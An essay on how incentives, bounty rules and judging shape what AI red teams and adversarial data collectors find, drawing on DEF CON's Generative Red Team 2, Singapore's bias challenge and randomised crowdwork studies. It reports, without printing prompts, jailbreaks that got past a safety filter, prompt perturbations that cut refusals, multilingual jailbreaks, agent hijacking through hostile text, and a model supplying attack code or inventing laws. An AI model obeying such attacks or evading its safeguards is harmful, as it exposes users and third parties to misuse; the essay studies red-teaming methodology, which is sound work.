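# How incentives and instructions shape what AI red teams find

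## Red teaming, adversarial data collection and a simple model of search

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, in order to learn how it can. The testers may be employees of the company that built the system, outside specialists, contest entrants or members of the public. Most of them send a language model (a program that answers text with text) one request after another and look for replies that its developers would not want it to give. AI companies report the results when they release a model, governments run their own exercises, and researchers turn the successful requests into datasets for testing later models.

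Adversarial data collection, a practice from language-processing research, is closely related to red teaming. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description: people interact with a model in real time and try to write examples that it gets wrong. The errors are mostly mundane, such as a wrong answer to a reading question. The examples are collected as data, and researchers hope that a model trained on them will rely less on superficial patterns. In both practices, people look for failures under instructions and for some reward, so evidence about one is often relevant to the other.

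### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to probe classified systems as an attacker would. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work.

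CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is less clear what counts as "breaking" a language model than breaking into a computer, where an intruder either gets in or does not. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming broadly, as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes that definition and reduces most exercises to four steps: gather a group of people, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse what they find.

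Majumdar and colleagues object to this use of the word. They think of red teaming as questioning a plan's assumptions from its conception, and say AI companies have reduced it to testing finished models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming and should draw on its mature methods. But prompting a finished model is the dominant form, and it is the form that produces counts of failures.

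### Two sessions

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker first had to label five practice examples correctly in a row. The worker then read one of ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever or the family of the physicist Michael Faraday, and was asked to write ten sentences that the paragraph either definitely supported or did not. After each sentence, the worker saw how the model had labeled it. One worker wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. The paragraph supports this, but the model got it wrong.

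Other workers, who could not see the first worker's label, then labeled each sentence. If three of them agreed, the sentence stayed in the dataset. If they disagreed, two more people labeled it, and it stayed if four of the five agreed. The writer earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model and passed this check. Sentences that the model classified correctly also stayed in the data but earned no bonus. After every 550 sentences, the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far and gave the workers the new version to test. They did this for twenty rounds, while earlier projects, including Adversarial NLI, had stopped after three or fewer.

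The red-teaming session took place in Singapore in November 2024, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes it in unusual detail. IMDA, the Singaporean government's media and technology agency, brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asia-Pacific countries, to look for cultural stereotypes in the output of four language models. In workshops beforehand, the testers had helped to pick the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. On the day, they chatted with the codenamed models once in English and once in a regional language. Their instructions were to act as benign users, not attackers. They flagged 2,209 replies that looked biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. An accepted failure is called a *find* here.

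Here the scoring system served the same purpose as the bonus. IMDA designed it to balance breadth across categories of bias, depth within each, variety of prompts and the number of turns in a conversation. It also wanted to encourage failures that took a single prompt, because those are easier to turn into automated tests later. Of the accepted finds, 86.1% took a single turn. IMDA reads this as a sign that bias is easy to draw out of the models. That may well be true, but the scoring also encouraged single-turn finds, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) summarises the next edition, in which the agency switched the target to apps that leak protected data, and participants found leaks. Points in that edition depended on how often participants solved each challenge.

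### Attempts, effort and hit rates

A little arithmetic covers both sessions. Sort the possible failures into kinds, and let N be the total number of attempts that testers make. The *effort share* e of a kind is the fraction of attempts that go to it. The *hit rate* h is the chance that one attempt at that kind succeeds. Then, for any kind c:

finds of kind c = N × e_c × h_c

Testers choose e, while the model under test largely determines h. The value of h is a probability rather than a yes or no because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. In the 2026 Singapore challenge, one app protected its data on one occasion and revealed it on another.

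Wallace and colleagues' results are consistent with h depending largely on the model and partly on the person attacking it. In a version of their experiment where the model never changed, the rate at which workers fooled it stayed roughly level over the twenty rounds, with some variation that the researchers attributed to different workers. When they retrained the model after each round, the rate fell. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts more emphasis on factors other than the model, arguing that a harm rate also depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat the organisers have in mind and the way they sample, and that changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

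Now suppose there are two kinds of failure. Kind A has a hit rate of 20% and kind B a hit rate of 2%. Testers have 1,000 attempts between them and earn one dollar per find. An attempt at A is worth 20 cents on average and an attempt at B is worth 2 cents, so testers who know this only attempt A. They end up with 200 finds in A and none in B.

| How testers split 1,000 attempts | Finds in A | Finds in B | B's share of finds | Overall success rate |
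|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 200 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Half on each | 100 | 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 10% on A, 90% on B | 20 | 18 | 47% | 3.8% |

The last row matters if real attempts are split the same way. Suppose 90% of attempts on the deployed system are of kind B, and attempts of each kind succeed as often as they do for the testers. Out of every 1,000 attempts, B then causes 18 failures and A causes 20, so B accounts for about 47% of failures. Testers paid per find would have missed nearly half of the real failures while turning in the longest list. The split that mirrors real use finds failures in the right proportions but gives the shortest list, with 38 finds, so testers paid per find would earn the least from it.

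The overall success rate ranges from 3.8% to 20%, even though every row tests the same model. Organisers often publish this figure as the *attack success rate*, the fraction of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates should be compared between systems only if the attacks come from comparable distributions of goals, and the standard of success and the number of tries at each goal are the same.

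Real testers do not know the hit rates when they start, but they learn. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe this from the tester's side in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They wrote 100 questions to fool a reading model on Dynabench, a platform for adversarial data collection, which scored 45 as successes. When one of them worked alone, a success took about 26 minutes. They noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they began asking for the "full location" of a story, and it kept giving only part of it. Over the four solo sessions, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from zero to 44%, then 50%, then 61%. They may have become more skilful at each kind of question, or they may have moved their effort to the kinds that worked. The totals would look the same either way, and with so few questions the rise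 could also be luck.

### When nothing turns up

Romero Diaz and colleagues could skip any passage that looked too hard, and they did. A footnote says they did not keep track of the passages they skipped, so we cannot tell from their data whether the model was strong on those passages or whether the three of them were tired and only expected it to be.

A report of "no finds in B" has the same problem. It might follow a thousand attempts at B or none, so readers need the number of attempts to interpret it. Even thirty genuine attempts with no finds are weak evidence that there is nothing to find, because with a true hit rate of 2%, all thirty would fail about 55% of the time.

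That number gives a simple upper bound on the hit rate, h. If each attempt independently succeeds with chance h, all n attempts fail with chance (1 − h)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) ≈ −3. For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so h ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. If n independent attempts produce no hits, the hit rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty attempts without a hit put the rate below about 10%, 150 below 2%, and 1,000 below 0.3%.

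Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples above thirty, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, adds that when a study claims zero events, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI, because the bound holds only for attempts like the ones testers made, and thirty rewordings of one request don't count as thirty independent attempts.

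A category may account for the most finds because the models are weak there or because testers spent longer on it. In Singapore, gender bias made up 26.1% of the accepted finds and socio-economic bias 19.0%. IMDA suggests that developers could use this breakdown to see where safeguards need strengthening. That may work, but only if they also have the number of attempts in each category.

### The argument, and an objection to it

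The case for treating counts of finds with suspicion can be put in four lines:

1. Testers choose where to look.
2. Pay and instructions move that choice.
3. An exercise records only the failures that somebody looked for.
4. So counts of finds describe the exercise as well as the system.

The skipped passages on Dynabench illustrate the opening line, which hardly anyone would dispute. The third line is close to arithmetic, since an effort share of zero gives zero finds whatever the hit rate. (Testers looking for one thing sometimes find another, but only because the other had a small, unplanned share of their effort.) The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about pay and instructions, which is empirical, and the effect could have turned out small. If testers spread their attempts in the same way under any scheme, organisers could compare their counts without much worry. In *On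 the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and concluded that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. One review is not enough to establish how strongly instructions, or pay, limit what testers find.

This conclusion is deliberately modest. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. After interviewing 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, they argue that choices about prompts, categories and metrics construct harmfulness in such work, rather than uncover something fixed. One can accept the four lines without accepting that claim, because the formula still includes the hit rate, and a system that fails at something 20% of the time is worse at it than one that fails 2% of the time.

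A long enough search is likely to find even rare failures. If each try succeeds with probability h, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − h)^K, which climbs quickly as K grows. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a prompt that works 1% of the time, which has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Kind B, at 2%, would need only about 150 tries for a 95% chance of turning up. Proportions therefore hardly matter to an organiser who wants a single example to prove that a failure is possible.

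Wallace and colleagues tested what happens when adversarial data collection continues for many rounds. After twenty rounds, workers had written 11,000 sentences about just ten paragraphs. A model trained on these sentences made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data, but it still scored only 84.4% on a separate set of expert-written sentences, where people scored 93.2%. Long, well-paid effort on a tiny subject had therefore not eliminated the model's failures. The model dates from 2021, so its score is no guide to current systems. The result is also not a clean test of the search, because a model can keep failing at something that workers did find.

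Rare failures are harder still. Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. At a rate of 1%, a tenfold shift takes 458 trials. Halving the rate roughly doubles the number needed, and below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't shift the odds twofold. Kaur proposes using a method that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones (illustrative numbers). When the harm rate is one in a thousand, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list.

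The sceptic's arithmetic also works only if e is above zero, because raising N doesn't help find a kind of failure that nobody looks for. If the fee per find stays the same, any further attempts will go to A as well.

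## What counts as a find

A bad output becomes a find only if it meets the organisers' *success criterion*, the rule for what they will accept. The payment for an accepted find is separate, and organisers can change either one without changing the other. OpenAI, for example, runs a bounty programme, which pays only for accepted finds, for safety problems in its products. When it launched the programme in March, OpenAI (2026) said that to meet its criterion, an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent (a model that browses or acts on the user's behalf) must work at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek reported that the payment is up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

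The earlier formula for finds assumed that judges accept every success. If they accept only a share a of the successes of kind c, it becomes:

finds of kind c = N × e_c × h_c × a_c

With a bounty of b dollars, an attempt is worth h × a × b on average. A tester who only wants money will avoid a kind of failure whether the judges reject it or accept it and pay nothing. But an accepted find is counted even when it is unpaid, so changing the criterion can change the count even if every tester carries on exactly as before.

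### Bad outputs, vulnerabilities and flaws

If a system behaves well 99% of the time, a tester who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad output. A single bad output in 100 tries, however nasty, is therefore not evidence against the 99% figure. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) add in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a widely used model with that record would still produce billions of toxic replies. If a company had to disclose each one as a separate vulnerability, it would file billions of reports, perhaps about a single cause.

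"Vulnerability" comes from computer security, where it means a weakness that could lead to harm, usually through an attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" more broadly, for any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw doesn't require an attacker. For example, lawyers have filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the model.

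Neither definition specifies how often the behaviour has to occur. Here, a *systematic flaw* is a failure that someone has shown to recur across a defined class of inputs.

These distinctions determine where a report can go, so a failure that counts as a find in one place can be out of scope in another. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that some accept only vulnerabilities, some accept only incidents that have already happened, and a few accept everything. Google sorts attacks through prompts into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme.

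### Generative Red Team 2

In August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. A second model, WildGuard, was meant to filter out harmful requests and replies. The community group AI Village ran the event, called Generative Red Team 2. The 2023 event had sought single examples of bad behaviour, but this time the organisers wanted statistics. Testers had to show that the system departed from its *model card*, the document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had filled the card with claims that no model could meet, including support for all common uses.

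*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes, from the judges' perspective, a two-day event in which testers filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The judges began with a three-part rubric. For "significance", they considered whether a report described a violation of the model card that warranted changing the card or the model. For "consistency", they considered whether a published evaluation already covered the case. For "evidence", they considered whether the tester had built a sound dataset and drawn a fair statistic from it. AI Village's *Rubric* advised testers to aim for a violation that no published evaluation covered. It said that disputing an existing evaluation would require stronger proof, and that adding a twist would be easier.

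Testers therefore had a reason to work around the published evaluations instead of checking them. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, which announced the next event, the organisers wrote that they had assumed the evaluations behind the card were accurate, but later saw that faulty ones could give false assurance. The rubric had allowed finds about faulty evaluations but made them harder to win.

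Before the event, the judges also ranked ideas from easy to hard in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*. The first was to pick an everyday use, such as medical advice, and measure where it becomes unsafe. Getting past the filter was near the end of the list, and the judges warned that they did not want "a small collection of jailbreak examples". (A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block.) Most submissions were still about getting past the safeguards. The judges sent most reports back on first review, most often because the tester had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

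After half a day of this, the judges changed the rules, as they explained in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They raised the bounty for a report that required a change to the model card from $50 to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. They also went back over everything submitted so far and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

Ten $50 bounties paid as much as one $500 bounty, so testers were better off writing jailbreaks if they could write ten in less time than it took to document one systematic flaw. McGregor and colleagues say that testers could mass-produce jailbreaks. At the end of the first day, the judges excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a more general failure.

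On the second day, another new rule required submissions to be in English. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET who took part, explains that the judges had struggled to grade samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The rule set a to zero for failures that appear only in other languages. His own first bounty was for a jailbreak that switched between Japanese and Korean, which the judges would have rejected a day later. IMDA avoided this limit in Singapore by recruiting testers from the countries whose languages it covered.

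### Two testers

McGregor and colleagues follow a participant they call the "security engineer", who won $2,350. Dustin Farley's account in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* lists winnings that add up to the same amount: two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for his body of work.

Farley missed the opening. He started with ordinary questions to see what the model could do, then tried requests it should refuse. The judges told him to quote the model card claim he was disputing and compare the failure rate it gave with the one he had observed. He asked them what a model card was. By closing time he had filed six reports, four of which had earned a lower-tier reward.

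The judges then ruled out single jailbreaks. Farley kept to the same category of attack but submitted new evidence, the results of running 20 prompts 25 times each. The judges wanted more data. After further revisions, they paid him $500, and a line was added to the model card stating that perturbing the prompt could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%.

At a refusal rate of 90%, 500 runs would produce about 50 failures. At the rates now in the card, they would produce 140 to 170, a difference far too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, since 25 runs of one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. Farley concluded that a solid case required at least 100 different prompts.

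Shea-Blymyer, whose story fits the "policy researcher" in McGregor and colleagues' account, was confused by the new tier and asked an organiser to explain the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw. He came away thinking he should switch from attacking the model to attacking the model card. The card did not mention legal advice. He first got OLMo to agree with common misreadings of the law, but he had to read every reply closely to check that it was wrong. So he switched to asking about laws that do not exist, since any summary of one must be invented and a judge can see that at once.

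He sent in eight prompts with statistics. The judges told him that he was close to a high-tier bounty but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote 12 more. The judges amended the card to say that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no replacement for a qualified professional. The report won the prize for best single submission. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice, but in documentation that the testers never saw. If the judges had counted that documentation as part of the card, the same model responses would not have exposed a gap in it.

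### What a change of rules can show

The rules changed partway through while many of the same people kept testing the same system, so the event somewhat resembles an experiment, though a weak one. It had no control group working under the old rules, and the judges changed several things within about a day. The testers were also learning, since by Saturday they had received individual feedback from the judges, and staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute had walked Farley through the testing software.

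While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they expected. When the filter caught a request, the software passed it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter set-up would have returned a fixed refusal. That made jailbreaks easier, so the large number of reports may be partly due to how often attacks succeeded rather than to the rules.

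McGregor and colleagues don't break the 200 reports down by day and type, so we cannot tell whether the proportion of jailbreaks fell after the exclusion. They believe the security engineer would have given up without his early $50 payments, and would not have won $500 twice without the stricter rule. Farley's timeline fits this, since he began his first $500 report right after noting the changes. But he and Shea-Blymyer both won prizes. Someone who left when single jailbreaks stopped earning money would be better evidence of the exclusion's drawbacks, but would be less likely to write about it.

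The two accounts do show that testers can respond to a stricter criterion in different ways. Farley gathered more evidence for a similar attack, while Shea-Blymyer looked elsewhere. On the first morning, testers submitted jailbreaks even though the judges had asked them not to. McGregor and colleagues attribute the focus on safeguards to the sort of person who attends DEF CON. To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of habit, organisers would have to randomly assign testers to different rules at the same event.

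### How judges shape the count

At DEF CON the judges read every report by hand, and CSET (2024) describes them working nonstop through the weekend. They consulted legal experts and looked up whether particular chemicals were dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the judges could handle all 200 reports partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. They advise a company that cannot judge reports about some use of its model to consider prohibiting that use. This is a reasonable way to limit the workload, but users may keep asking legal questions, for example, after the developer has disclaimed them, and failures on those questions would no longer count as finds.

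Organisers also decide what makes a report convincing. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) asks of a contest with a $500,000 prize pool, "Who decides what counts as evidence?" Shea-Blymyer's switch to imaginary laws suggests that testers consider what organisers will accept. He moved from errors that took a lot of work to check towards errors that anyone could verify, although a subtle misreading of a real law may well be more dangerous.

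Larger exercises often use a model as the judge. (The organisers at DEF CON tried some automated scorers and found them "more confusing than useful".) Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors enter the attack success rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly passes as successes. On average:

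recorded rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The recorded rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different errors on each system. It counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

The formula matters most for rare failures. If a kind of failure has a true hit rate of 2%, and the judge correctly passes 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, the recorded rate is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the recorded successes were actually failed attempts.

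Real judges can do much worse than this one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four models under five methods of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful did not help. On one model's replies, a judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary use, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the easy refusals.

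The judges' accuracy also varied with the type of harm, so automated counts may lean towards harms that are easy to recognise. One remedy in the study was to keep only the 41 of 100 requests that the judges handled best. This raised their average accuracy to 70%, but an evaluation built on those requests has the same drawback, because it leaves out the harms that judges find difficult.

A success-rate threshold can hide failures even when the judging is perfect. Under OpenAI's 50% rule, an attack that hijacks an agent one time in ten does not qualify. But if an attacker places the hostile text where 1,000 agents will read it, about 100 will obey it. The rule saves judges from reviewing many flukes, and it also gives testers a reason to keep improving unreliable attacks.

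### When the harm depends on who is asking

Farley's second $500 bounty was for finding that OLMo often supplied code for a certain attack on websites if the request described the code as harmless. Criminals use such code, but so do security professionals checking their own sites. McGregor and colleagues repeatedly encountered replies whose harmfulness depended on the user's state of mind. If the user had a benign purpose, a refusal might have been the mistake.

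Suppose a fraction p of the people who send a request would misuse the answer, each doing harm H, and the rest would each gain a benefit B. Answering does more harm than good when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B. If H is 50 times B, that happens when more than about 2% of askers are malicious. So the same reply can be a failure on one website and good service on another. A judge who has only the transcript doesn't know p, H or B. H should include only the harm that the answer adds. OpenAI's programme reflects this by excluding jailbreaks that yield information anyone could easily find with a search engine.

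The judges at DEF CON could avoid this difficulty by checking the results against the model card. Farley reported that OLMo answered 35% of his cybercrime requests overall, and at least half of those about the website attack. If the card states a much higher refusal rate, it needs correcting whatever the askers intended. I think this is a sound find about the documentation, though it leaves open whether the replies did any harm. Judging a model against its card also gives the developer a good deal of control over what counts as a flaw, since, as McGregor, Anoke and Judd observe, a model without a stated purpose cannot have flaws in this sense. OLMo's card made extravagant claims, which allowed reports that a vaguer card would have prevented.

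In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labelers instead judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. People can apply that standard fairly consistently, but it measures the model's willingness to help more than how dangerous its answer is.

Some collections of test prompts don't define what counts as a find. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were fine. A high success rate on requests like these is weak evidence of danger.

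### Should a single example count?

AI Village included the $50 tier because some newcomers could produce a bad output but would have needed much more time to build a statistical case, and the organisers wanted the event to stay fun for them. McGregor and colleagues agree that the small payments encouraged people to continue. Single examples can also give early warning. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof", which reveals unexpected problems without measuring them. Farley noticed on the Friday that the model behaved strangely when he disrupted the text of a prompt, well before he could say how often, and the behaviour was later noted in the model card. A single prompt can also demonstrate a systematic flaw, as with the universal jailbreaks for which OpenAI now offers $50,000.

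The main counterargument is that reports take up judges' time. McGregor and colleagues liken each report to a small peer review, and the fiftieth jailbreak of a familiar type adds almost nothing. They recommend building a reporting process around systematic violations while still giving single examples limited recognition.

This seems right, and the most useful limit would probably be to pay for only the first example of each kind. That would preserve the early warning and remove the profit from mass-producing similar prompts. Judges would still have to decide when two prompts are of the same kind, and sorting out duplicates was already a burden for the judges at DEF CON.

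## Bonuses for each error the model makes

Under *pay per error*, a tester earns a fixed sum for each error the model makes, whatever the kind. Researchers who collect adversarial data usually add this bonus to a base rate, so that a tester who never fools the model still earns something.

Researchers who pay a bonus for each error usually also tell workers that the goal is to fool the model, and show them the model's answer after each try. Either could change what people write even without the bonus. Someone who likes puzzles may look for errors for fun, and someone who sees the model get every date right may get bored and stop asking about dates. Base pay matters too, because it rewards finishing quickly. To show that the bonus caused a change, an experimenter would have to vary the bonus while keeping the goal, the feedback and the base pay the same.

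### Two early pay schemes

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a short passage and told them whether to write a sentence that was definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each of these three labels. The worker kept trying until the model made an error or they reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke ties. Workers earned a bonus on top of the standard rate for each error that passed this check, and the researchers raised the pay as the rounds got harder. They don't give the amounts.

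Without the check, writers would also have earned bonuses for many apparent errors that checkers did not confirm. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of sentences, but checkers confirmed errors on only 18.3% of all sentences. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors.

The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018. Later rounds used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, trained on the sentences from earlier rounds. Between the first and second rounds, the average number of tries per confirmed error rose from 3.4 to 6.4, and the average time rose from 199 to 355 seconds.

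The kinds of error changed as well. The researchers had 500 confirmed errors from each round labeled by type of inference. Reasoning about numbers and quantities appeared in 38% of them in the first round, 32% in the second, and 10% in the third (the paper's text gives 17%). New source texts could explain most of the drop in the third round, rather than workers giving up on numbers as the model got better at them. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, while the third added news, fiction and transcripts of speech, which contain fewer numbers. Between the second and third rounds, the share of passages containing a number fell from 73% to 42%, and the share of workers' sentences containing one fell by nearly the same proportion, from 27% to 15%.

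*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) kept the texts the same and changed only the model. It reports no separate bonus. Workers earned $2.00 per task for writing up to five reading questions, and only questions that the model got wrong counted. The researchers reviewed samples of each worker's questions and discarded everything from 99 workers whose questions weren't good enough. For the test data, three other people tried to answer each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one gave the writer's answer.

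Under this scheme, workers earn less per hour against stronger models. A task took 552 seconds on average against BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, 722 against BERT and 686 against RoBERTa. Workers therefore earned about $13 an hour against BiDAF and about $10 against the other two.

Bartolo and colleagues compared the results with SQuAD, a popular set of reading questions that people wrote without a model to beat. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions written against the stronger models, BERT and RoBERTa, more often needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The researchers describe the adversarial questions as more diverse overall, but comparisons, such as which of two people was elected earlier, became rarer against the stronger models. They made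 up 11 of the 100 questions against BiDAF, one against BERT and three against RoBERTa. These counts are small, but BiDAF was much worse at comparisons than the other two models, which fits the idea that workers write the types of questions that beat the model.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues ran an experiment on adversarial data collection with 984 workers, of whom 741 wrote questions and the rest did other work such as checking. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to try to fool BERT, try to fool a slightly better model, ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model present. All writers used the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. In the two adversarial arms, each question that fooled the model earned another $0.15, so a worker who fooled it with all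 five questions doubled their pay. The whole project, including pilot studies, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Workers wrote around 50,000 questions in each arm. The BERT dataset contains about 13,600 that fooled the model, which suggests a success rate of roughly 27% and an average bonus of about 20 cents per task.

The researchers took two sets of questions from each adversarial arm. The first contains only questions that fooled the model. The second is a random sample of all the questions the workers wrote, with the same number per passage as the first. The researchers also drew a matching set from the ordinary arm. The random set roughly shows where workers spent their effort, while the fooling set contains what a red-team report would list as finds. The counts below are from sets of 1,130 questions each for BERT and 1,456 each for ELECTRA.

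| Type of question | Ordinary arm | Adversarial arm, random set | Adversarial arm, fooling set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" (BERT) | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| "When" (BERT) | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| "Who" (BERT) | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| "What" (ELECTRA) | 542 | 619 | 641 |
| About dates (ELECTRA) | 223 | 157 | 86 |

In the effort-share model, a type's share of finds divided by its share of attempts equals its hit rate divided by the average hit rate. For "when" questions against BERT, that ratio is 50/103, or about 0.49, so they fooled the model about half as often as the average question. Workers also wrote about 30% fewer of them than in the ordinary arm (103 against 148). Multiplying 0.70 by 0.49 gives 0.34, the ratio of 50 to 148. Most of the drop from 148 to 50 came from BERT being good at dates, and a smaller part from workers avoiding "when" questions. The figures for ELECTRA are similar, at 0.70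 for attempts and 0.55 for relative hit rate. The split is approximate because the researchers used only passages where the model had failed at least once.

The evidence on numerical reasoning is less clear. In samples of 100 questions, it appeared in 7 from the ordinary arm, 18 from the random set of attempts against BERT and 11 from the set that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was weak at such questions and that workers noticed. If so, numerical questions should have been more common in the fooling set than in the random set. They were less common, though the difference could easily be chance. For ELECTRA, the corresponding counts were 10, 9 and 8, which show no clear shift.

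### Training on the errors

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on each set, and those trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions. For example, RoBERTa scored 9.1 points higher on the hardest set from *Beat the AI* after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones.

On 12 outside datasets, however, BERT usually did better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones. The difference was significant on nine datasets and exceeded ten points on six. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT answered 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training, 30.3% after training on the random adversarial set and 23.5% after training on the fooling set. The random set also beat the fooling set in most of the other comparisons. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model therefore seems to have made the training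 data worse, as one would expect if those questions were less varied than the full set of attempts. One of the main exceptions was DROP, where adversarial training often helped. DROP's creators had also used a model to screen out easy questions.

A later experiment, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite on a similar collection of outside datasets. It also assigned workers at random and paid everyone the same base rate, with a bonus in the adversarial arms for fooling the model. A model trained on the adversarial questions scored 58.8 on the outside datasets, against 52.0 for one trained on ordinary questions. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues paid the bonus only after other people had confirmed the error, whereas Kaushik and colleagues paid it whenever the model's answer differed enough from the worker's and checked about a fifth of the questions afterwards.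 Confirming errors first might have produced cleaner data, but the training sets were also much smaller (2,000 questions instead of more than 11,000), and the passages and the model to beat were different. It's hard to say which of these differences reversed the result.

### What the bonus did by itself

Kaushik and colleagues assigned workers at random, so they can attribute the differences between their arms to adversarial collection as a whole. But the adversarial arms added the goal of fooling the model, the live feedback and the bonus all at once, so the design can't show how much the bonus mattered. Workers who saw BERT get dates right might have stopped asking "when" questions even without a bonus.

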